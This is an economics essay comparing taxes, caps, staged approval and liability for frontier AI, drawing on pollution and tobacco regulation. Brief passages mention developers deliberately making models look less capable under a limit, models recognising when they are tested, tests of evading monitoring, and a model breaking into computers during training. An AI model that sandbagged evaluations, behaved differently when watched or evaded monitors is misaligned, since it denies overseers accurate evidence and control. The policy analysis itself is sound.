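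A danger threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose a lake's fish survive up to 100 tonnes of acid a year and die above it. One more tonne at that point destroys the whole fishery, so *b* is enormous. Under a tax, the total might reach 101 tonnes in a year when reductions were expensive, but a cap of 95 tonnes would prevent this.

This argument requires knowing roughly where the threshold is. If scientists know only that it lies between 50 and 150 tonnes, with every point equally likely, each additional tonne in that range adds 1 percentage point to the chance of killing the fish. The expected benefit of removing a tonne is then constant, so *b* is zero and the rule favours a tax again.

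Weitzman's basic rule also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit. In *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Choice* (1996), Stavins showed how much this assumption can matter. If the two tend to move together, their covariance divided by *c* is subtracted from the tax's advantage. In the first row of the table, suppose each tonne removed is worth 50 cents more whenever it costs $2 more to remove, and 50 cents less whenever it costs $2 less. The covariance is then 1, and dividing it by *c* gives 50 cents, which cancels the tax's advantage.

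For the most capable AI models, the cost and benefit of restriction probably rise together. If a model turns out to be unusually powerful, holding it back could forgo large earnings but may also protect people most. A developer facing a tax would be most willing to pay it for such a model. This seems a better reason to limit capability directly than the threshold argument, since nobody knows where a threshold for AI might be. Such a limit would still need a quantity that someone can measure.

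### Permits for computation

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a permit market for the computation that companies use to run AI models. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficiency, which they expect to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies, who could profit from needing less computation. They argue that spreading AI among more companies would also make advanced AI safer, although preventing catastrophe isn't the proposal's purpose.

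Emissions are a weak reason for a separate market. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI, answering about 2.5 billion prompts a day, causes about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. At the Environmental Protection Agency's $190 a tonne, the damage comes to about $60,000 a day, or roughly two-thousandths of a cent per prompt. Training adds more, but a carbon price would cover both training and prompts without anyone having to count computations.

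The effect of permits depends largely on how the government allocates them. It can give each company permits for a share of its past use. More commonly, as Bornstein and Bedi explain, existing carbon markets multiply a company's current output by a benchmark for efficient production, so a steelmaker that doubles its output receives twice as many permits. An AI scheme designed this way would reward companies for using less computation per answer, but it would not set a firm limit on total computation.

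Rewarding efficiency could even make dangerous models easier to build. Bornstein and Bedi admire DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that responded to American limits on chip exports by matching leading models at a fraction of the cost. Their example also shows that developers can respond to scarce compute by learning to use it more efficiently. A steelworks that learns to make steel with less smoke benefits its neighbours, but a model trained with less compute is just as dangerous as before, and more people can afford to train it.

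The paper also describes a deposit scheme that deals with harm more directly. A company would get its deposit back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would give the company a reason to be careful, though only up to the size of the deposit.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union and California already use training compute in their AI laws, but neither limits it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

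California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law does not limit how often a developer can cross either threshold, provided it meets the requirements.

Compute works reasonably well as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and that it had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since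 June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

The disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Still, a lower threshold would help only temporarily. Nesov guesses that new methods from 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third, for example from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶. If efficiency tripled every year, moving the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would keep the same kind of model covered for about two more years.

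### A limit on capability itself

If compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, an agreement could limit capability instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes a way to measure it. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

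Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone might be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

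Regulators may have little time to decide. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a developer about seven weeks at the recent pace, compared with almost eleven months at the earlier one.

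Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a loss of 1.00 per token, the second has a loss of 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character would fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, and someone would have to keep it out of their training data. OpenAI currently uses a sample of its own code.

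### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), show how much this second stage can add. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results.

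| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers could also get around such a limit, for example by keeping some of their best material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Smokers respond in much the same way when they inhale more deeply after a tax increase.

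Kaplan seems right that loss can't be the only measure, but an imperfect limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies under a cap would have more reason to improve the later stages of training. Perplexity may also track progress unusually badly in OpenAI's older models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress had to come from elsewhere. Since then pretraining has improved quickly. Pachocki also proposed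 limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", not on perplexity alone.

Kaplan would use a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes reporting how much research AI does and how well people oversee it.

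These measures track the danger more closely, but companies could game them too. Epoch AI, which created the original index, warns that developers can train for particular tests to make their models look better than they are. A limit would give developers the opposite incentive, to make a model look worse, which may be easier because they can just put less effort into bringing out its abilities. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

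### Does AI have an equivalent of the tonne?

Permits for pollution from data centres can be measured in tonnes. For the risks from advanced AI, compute seems to be the closest equivalent, because inspectors can count chips and add up the operations that different companies use. But trading carbon permits is safe only because it doesn't matter which firm emits a given tonne, and the same may not be true of compute.

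Compute doesn't work like this. Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁵ operations, and one of them buys all the others' permits. The total is still 10²⁶, but the buyer can now train one model ten times as large as any the group could have trained before. Trading would tend to produce this result, because the developer with the most ambitious plans would probably bid the most. (Jensen and colleagues' model suggests that having a single leader can also make a race safer, so the net effect on risk is unclear.)

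Perplexity and capability scores can't be added across models. Two mediocre models aren't equivalent to one brilliant model, and one company staying further below a limit doesn't make it safe for another to exceed it. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whether two gaps on a capability index are equal depends on the assumptions behind the index, much as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't clearly the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130.

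OpenAI's proposal is therefore a performance standard that every company would have to meet, not a cap on a shared total. Economists' main complaint about uniform standards is weaker here. Trading saved the two power stations money because it didn't matter which of them removed the last tonne. But if any one developer could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to take precautions, even those for whom they are expensive.

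The limit could still be set at the wrong level, and the same score could mean different things for models trained differently. Regulators may do better to use compute and perplexity to choose which models to examine first, then decide about each model using direct evidence of what it can do.

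## Testing and approval before release

Direct evidence about a new AI model takes time to collect, so someone has to decide what the developer may do in the meantime. A rule requiring approval before sale keeps a product off the market until a regulator has judged the evidence. Governments regulate new medicines this way, and since 2009 the United States has done the same with new tobacco products. The delay is wasteful when a product turns out to be harmless. The rule makes most sense when nobody yet knows how harmful the product is and its maker is more optimistic about it than everyone else.

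### When the developer expects less harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this situation with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its algorithm to everyone or only to a limited group, and either release may reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the developer releases it to everyone or withdraws it. The harm to other people grows with the number of users. Users pay the developer everything the algorithm is worth to them, so the developer's profit equals the benefit to users. The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is.

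Suppose a full release earns 60 per period and does either 1,000 of harm to other people per period or none. Society puts the chance of harm at 10 percent and the developer at 2 percent, so society expects harm of 100 per period and the developer expects 20.

The government could wait and charge the developer for any harm the algorithm causes. If the developer shared society's beliefs, it would weigh a benefit of 60 against an expected charge of 100 and not release the algorithm. But this developer expects to pay only 20, so it releases the algorithm expecting a net gain of 40, while society expects a net loss of 40. The government could fix this by charging five times the harm, but only if it knew that this developer underestimates the danger by a factor of five. The same penalty would be far too high for a developer with realistic beliefs.

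### The value of a small test

Suppose testing the algorithm on 1 percent of the population always reveals whether it is harmful. In the first period, society expects to lose 1 percent of 40, or 0.4. In the second, there is a 90 percent chance that the algorithm is harmless and society gains 60, for an expected gain of 54. The expected total is 53.6. Releasing the algorithm to everyone at once would also reveal whether it is harmful, but society would expect to lose 40 in the first period, and the expected total would be only 14. Society would gain nothing if the algorithm were never released.

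A test may need more people than this. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a larger test is more likely to produce information but that each extra user adds less than the one before. Let *x* be the share of the population in the test, *k* the share at which information becomes certain, and (*x*/*k*)ᵃ the chance of information from a smaller test, where *a* is less than 1. Let *R* be the expected gain from a well-informed decision in the second period, divided by the expected loss from a full release in the first. If the two periods count equally, the best test size is

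*x* = *k* × (*aR*/*k*)^(1/(1 − *a*)),

or *k* if the formula gives a larger number. In the example, *R* is 54/40, or 1.35. If *a* is ½ and only a full release makes information certain, so that *k* is 1, the best test covers 46 percent of the population.

This helps explain why a tax set in advance also fails. If the regulator charges 100 for a full release and proportionally less for a smaller one, the developer won't release to everyone immediately. But the developer thinks there is a 98 percent chance that the test will go well, so it values the information at 58.8 instead of 54 and chooses a test covering 54 percent of the population instead of 46. The regulator could correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs. But if it asked, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are, because pessimists would pay a lower tax.

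When developers' beliefs are hidden from the regulator, the best tax still produces the right outcome in the second period. The regulator charges nothing if the test results are good and takes all the revenue if they are bad. In the first period, however, every developer faces the same rate, which can be right only on average, and more optimistic developers run larger tests.

### The two-stage rule

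Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator directly limit how many people can use an algorithm. At the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise allows only a test with the best number of users. At the second stage, it reviews the test results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

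In the model, this limit on how many people a developer can serve produces the best outcome however optimistic the developer is. An optimist would like to serve at least as many people as the limit allows, so every developer stops at the limit and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is. An extreme tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit could do the same, but it would effectively be a limit. The rule also works when users overlook harm to themselves, and is needed more in that case because the developer can charge them more.

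"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. In the example, limiting the first release to 1 percent of people avoids 39.6 of expected loss if society is right, but gives up 39.6 of expected gain if the developer is right. The limit is worthwhile only if the regulator is more likely to be right than the developer. There is some reason to think it is, because the developer profits from believing that its product is safe, and when several companies could release something similar, the most optimistic one will tend to go first. But an overly fearful regulator could do real damage under this rule, and the model includes nothing that would correct the error.

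The regulator also has to know what the algorithm is worth to users and how quickly a test would reveal the danger. Small tests are likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for 30 days, and a dangerous model causes a disaster once in every 10 million days of use. The test has only a 3 percent chance of revealing the danger, so a clean result should lower society's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 9.7 percent. Red-teamers, experts who deliberately try to make a model do harm, may find dangers in a week that ordinary users wouldn't run into for years.

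Finally, the second stage requires that the developer can still withdraw the product. A company can do this by switching off a model that runs only on its own computers, but not after publishing the model for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the regulator either allows or forbids the product at the start. That seems too restrictive for AI, because a developer can first test a model on its own computers and decide later whether to publish it.

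### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, a technology that can spread through many sectors of the economy may or may not lead to a disaster. People learn which is true as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. With the paper's illustrative numbers, people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 percent.

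If the disaster comes, half of the sectors using the technology can't stop using it, so it is best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capability. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little value in this example, since people discount the future at 4 percent a year and most of the value of a technology growing at 3.8 percent lies far ahead. A delay of decades would be much harder to justify with a higher discount rate.

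In this model, the right tax on each sector equals the expected damage that its firms ignore. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth four times a sector's output and its firms would bear half of that. With the lower growth rate, the formula gives a starting tax of about 71 percent of the output they produce with the new technology. Firms respond correctly to this tax because they and the regulator agree about the chance of a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues drop that assumption. A single tax for all sectors would do less well because it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses may work better if those are also the uses where firms themselves risk least.

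In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning." He assumes that people discover harm only through use, with a probability proportional to the number of users, so they learn nothing by delaying release. If the developer can withdraw the product, even someone who expects it to do more harm than good may want to release it widely to find out. If nobody can withdraw it, an optimist should be more careful, while a moderate pessimist may want to start small.

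The algorithm that earns 60 and may cause 1,000 in harm shows how much these assumptions matter. The table uses society's beliefs and covers the case where the developer can withdraw the algorithm, unless otherwise noted.

| How the danger comes to light | Best first release | Expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| With time alone | Nobody | 54 |
| Through a test on 1 percent of people | 1 percent | 53.6 |
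| Through use, with early users revealing most | 46 percent | 18.2 |
| Through use, in proportion to the number of users | Everybody | 14 |
| In proportion to users, with no way to withdraw | Nobody | 0 |

Testing before release can reveal some harms from AI better than others. Testers can find out whether a model can break into computers without releasing it to the public, and a regulator can reasonably require those results first. Emotional dependence and effects on politics are harder to test for before release because they depend on how millions of people behave. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings but may miss how students or social media users adapt to a new system. For these harms, watching closely after release and stepping in early may work better than a long wait for approval.

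A later paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025), is more favourable to taxes. It considers developers choosing among several lines of research with uncertain harms. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it as finding that a tax set in advance reaches the best outcome if the government can choose the rates freely. They attribute the difference from their own result to their model's assumption that developers hold private beliefs that differ from the regulator's.

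A regulator that doesn't know how people will learn could limit the speed of release. A company might, for example, serve 1 percent of its customers for a month, then 10 percent, then everyone. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and show that a cap on how fast a technology may grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for limits on quantity when the regulator doesn't know what the developer might discover. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator that knew more about the danger could often do better on average.

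### When the worst case dominates

All these models give the expected harm a finite value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman questioned whether this is always possible.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it one-fifth as likely. The expected losses are then $100 billion, $200 billion, $400 billion and so on, and their sum has no limit. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss one-twentieth as likely, the expected losses are $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, which add up to $200 billion. Statisticians say the first distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails where data are scarce, because a few observations can't rule out a world much more variable than it has seemed so far.

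Weitzman was measuring losses in welfare, which can grow without limit even though losses in dollars can't. In a standard economic formula, losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and the harm per dollar approaches infinity as they approach having nothing. Expected harm can then be infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman recognised that capping the harm makes the expected harm finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose.

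William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions, including a fat enough tail and unlimited harm from falling consumption. The same reasoning implies that we should spend nearly all our income to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, but people don't value small risks that way. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

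Nordhaus seems right that policy can't be based on infinite harm. Treating a harm as infinite would forbid releasing an AI model that added any risk of extinction, but it would also forbid holding back a model that might prevent a deadly pandemic. His point about responding in time is less reassuring for AI, since an accident could happen before any warning. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a related economic model by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In that model, whether to use AI depends on how much people dislike risk and whether there is a limit to the welfare that extra consumption can bring. Weitzman's argument doesn't establish how large a risk a regulator should accept, but it is a reason to focus testing more on the worst outcomes and less on average performance.

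### Approval for tobacco products

The US Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get the FDA's authorisation before selling a tobacco product that wasn't on the American market on 15 February 2007. Under the main route, a company must show that selling the product is appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA must consider both smokers who might switch to the product and nonusers who might start.

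Cigarettes already on sale in 2007 could stay on the market, and the Act doesn't let the FDA ban cigarettes altogether. A company can also get a new cigarette authorised more easily if it is "substantially equivalent" to an old one. E-cigarettes had barely reached the US by 2007, so there were almost no earlier products that new ones could be equivalent to. The law thus made it easier to introduce another cigarette than an e-cigarette, which is probably much less harmful to smokers.

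The harm from this bias depends on who uses the new product. Suppose an e-cigarette does a tenth as much harm as a cigarette. Each smoker who switches avoids nine-tenths of the harm from smoking, and each nonsmoker who starts vaping adds one-tenth. Authorising the product then reduces total harm as long as fewer than nine nonsmokers start for every smoker who switches. The FDA must make this comparison when it decides, but smokers who would have switched keep smoking in the meantime.

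Many e-cigarettes stayed on sale without authorisation. The FDA extended its rules to them in 2016 but let existing products stay on sale while companies prepared their applications, and it kept postponing the deadline until a court set one for September 2020. Companies then applied for more than 6 million products, about 4.5 million of them from a single company. The agency authorised its first e-cigarette in October 2021. Juul applied in 2020, was refused in 2022 and received authorisation in July 2025. By then the FDA had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products, while shops sold many others illegally.

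Teenage vaping rose during this long delay. The United States had in effect released e-cigarettes to everyone and tried to judge them afterwards, when many users were already dependent on nicotine and sellers were hard to police. Withdrawing a product was legally possible but much harder in practice. Applicants also complained that the FDA had changed what evidence it wanted after they applied, although the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency in 2025.

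An approval system for AI might avoid the backlog if it covered only the most capable models, since few companies can train them. Reviews would still have to be fast. A five-year review like Juul's would effectively ban an AI model, because newer models would replace it long before the review ended. Favouring existing products could also do harm if it kept people on older models with weaker safeguards. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, which increases the gravest risks. The case for examining new products more strictly than old ones is therefore stronger for AI than it was for tobacco.

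### Project Glasswing and the Senate bill

AI companies have begun to limit some releases voluntarily. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people doubted that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now cite Project Glasswing as an example, under which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

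Under Glasswing, the selected organisations also used Mythos to secure their own software, a purpose that the two-stage model leaves out. The delay could therefore reduce the harm from a later release as well as reveal it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A developer can thus change the product at the second stage, as well as release or withdraw it. This option makes testing more valuable than the two-stage rule suggests.

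Voluntary restraint is a weak substitute for a rule. In the model, a developer limits its first release only if it expects its own share of the harm to outweigh the profit. It also chooses a larger test than society would want. Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos and when to release a similar model more widely, and a less cautious company could have skipped the test.

In September 2026, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were discussing a bill to make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), officials could block the release of certain advanced models they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact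 Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

This resembles the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' rule, but the reports don't mention a compulsory limited release as the first stage. The burden of proof also seems to differ from that in the tobacco law. A tobacco company must make its case before selling a new product, whereas under the Senate draft a model might go on sale unless officials objected. This difference can decide the outcome when nobody has much evidence. A court reviewing a blocked release would want reasons, and officials worried about a disaster that has never happened might have few to offer. Requiring the developer to supply test results would help them.

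The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing and verification, according to Stan. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a separate framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). As of early December, senators don't appear to have introduced the bill, so the power to block a release remains a proposal.

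### Harm before release

A cigarette harms almost nobody until someone smokes it, so approval before sale comes early enough to prevent harm. An AI model can do harm before it is released. Criminals or a foreign government could steal it from the developer, or it could break into other computers during training or testing. The developer's own staff may also use it for months before customers do, perhaps to write the software meant to keep later models under control.

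*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the danger as coming from the gap between what the most advanced AI can do and what people know how to make safe. As long as the gap stays open, the risk continues even if development stops. For example, if the gap carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance over three years is about 3 percent. It is still about 3 percent if a regulator blocks a model's release for those years while its developer keeps using it and safety research makes no progress. Blocking the release reduces the risk only to the extent that the danger comes from outside users, or that researchers use the time to close the gap.

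A regulator could step in earlier, as the FDA does when it reviews a company's plans for a new medicine before the first trials on people. For AI, the equivalent points would be before a large training run and before staff start using the finished model. The regulator would have less evidence before training because there would be no model to test. But it could check whether the developer's computers are secure, whether the model will have internet access during training, and whether someone can shut it down quickly, all without estimating how likely a disaster is.

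## Liability and the tobacco lawsuits

A regulator who tests a model or blocks its release acts before anyone gets hurt. Under liability, the developer decides whether to go ahead, and a court makes it pay if the model harms someone. Economists treat the expected payment as a price on harm, and in the smoke example full liability led to the same output as a tax. Courts use two main liability rules, but only strict liability gives that result.

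### Care and activity

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. To compare the two rules, suppose a company delivers a dangerous chemical by truck. The *q*th delivery of the day earns the company 20 − *q* dollars before it spends anything on care, and care reduces the expected harm to other people.

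| Care per delivery | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Moderate | $3 | $4 | $7 |
| High | $6 | $2 | $8 |

Moderate care has the lowest total cost. Under strict liability, the company bears the total cost, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would regard moderate care as reasonable. The company would take moderate care, because spending $3 is better than owing $10.

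The company makes more deliveries under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, each delivery costs it $7, so it stops at 13. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the remaining $4 of harm, so each delivery costs it $3 and it makes 17. Together, the four extra deliveries cost society $10 more than they earn. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, set out this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do.

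The distinction between negligence and strict liability matters most for products that stay dangerous even when the maker is careful. Careful manufacturing doesn't make cigarettes safe, so a careful tobacco company could sell billions of packs and owe nothing under negligence. Courts already apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous despite precautions. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of keeping a tiger, whose owner is in many places liable for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions he took. Whether advanced AI belongs in this category depends on how much risk remains after a developer has done everything reasonable, which nobody yet knows.

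Strict liability also has drawbacks. A hospital that expects full compensation for a cyberattack has less reason to update its software, though a court can reduce the award if the hospital was careless. Strict liability can also keep useful products from being released, because the developer pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose a model that anyone can download is worth $100 million to its users, does $40 million of harm and earns its developer $10 million. Society gains $60 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. He also thinks it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself.

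### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation. One is whether companies know more than officials about the risk and how to reduce it. If they do, that favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them. Two others can favour regulation. Liability gives a company no reason to consider harm beyond what it can pay for, or harm for which nobody will sue, perhaps because the losses are small and scattered or appear decades later.

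The remaining test is administrative cost, which for liability includes legal fees, the litigants' time and the cost of running the courts, as Shavell notes in a later survey. Liability costs little when accidents are rare, whereas regulators have to inspect even companies that never hurt anyone. But if millions of people suffer harm, one rule or tax is far cheaper than millions of lawsuits.

| Test | Cigarettes | Factory pollution | Frontier AI |
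|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Companies at first, but officials knew plenty by the 1960s | Often officials, who can study whole cities | Developers, though they may be too optimistic |
| Could the injurer pay? | Not for all the harm | Sometimes | For ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe |
| Would victims sue? | Rarely with success | Rarely, since the smoke has many sources | Yes for a traceable attack, but less often for scattered harm |
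| Which costs less to run? | A tax | Monitoring of chimneys | Unclear, with few developers to inspect but immature tests |
| Better main instrument | Tax or regulation | Regulation or a pollution price | Liability for ordinary accidents, regulation for the gravest risks |

Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI fits this conclusion less well than pollution does, because developers know much more than officials about their own models. Their greater knowledge is a good reason to make them share it, but it does little to help victims of a disaster that no company could pay for.

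### Forty years of failed suits

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, but the companies paid them no damages for the next four decades. Juries tended to think that smokers had chosen to smoke, especially after warnings appeared on packs in 1966. Lung cancer also takes decades to develop and has other causes, so a plaintiff had to prove that cigarettes, and often one company's cigarettes, had caused a particular tumour. In the best-known case, a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 in 1988 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992.

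The companies also had a financial advantage in each case. Suppose a smoker's claim is worth $500,000, has a 10 percent chance of success and costs $300,000 to bring. The expected award is $50,000, so no lawyer paid from the award will take it. The company has much more at stake, because losing one case would encourage others. If a defeat would bring 1,000 more suits at a cost of $300,000 each, the company can justify spending millions to win the first.

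Two changes in 1994 broke this pattern. Thousands of pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied by a paralegal, reached Congress and the newspapers. They showed that the company had known far more about addiction and disease than it admitted. A federal court later found that the major companies had committed fraud. Mississippi then sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

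Other states followed. The companies couldn't blame a state for the damage, because it had never chosen to smoke. A state could also use statistics on thousands of patients instead of proving what had caused each person's cancer, and the combined claim was large enough to pay for good lawyers. The states sought their gross medical costs, without subtracting the pension savings from early deaths that Viscusi had counted.

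In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the states' lawyers agreed on a national settlement, called the Resolution, which needed approval from Congress. The companies would have paid about $370 billion, enough to raise the price of a pack of cigarettes by an estimated 62 cents, according to an essay from the free-market foundation FEE. In return, they would have received immunity from new class actions and from punitive damages for their past conduct, and the settlement would have capped what individuals could win. President Clinton wanted a price increase of $1.50 a pack and stronger powers for the FDA. The legislation failed in the Senate in 1998.

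The states then settled without Congress. Olson's *Puff, the Magic Settlement* puts the total at $206 billion for the 46 states that joined the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, after separate deals worth $40 billion with the other four. The agreement also restricted advertising and ended the states' claims, but individual smokers could still sue.

### A settlement that worked like a tax

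Damages for past harm are normally a fixed debt. If a company owes $1 billion for cigarettes it has already sold, its most profitable price stays the same, and its shareholders bear the loss. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, however, each company's payments depend mainly on how many cigarettes it sells after the settlement. Each additional pack increases what the company owes, as a cigarette tax would, and the companies raised their prices accordingly.

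In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) had already identified this feature in the 1997 Resolution. They estimated that the deal would cost the companies about $1 billion a year and bring the government about $13 billion. The lawyers could claim fees as though they had won hundreds of billions in damages. Consumers, "in whose name many of the lawsuits were filed", were the only losers.

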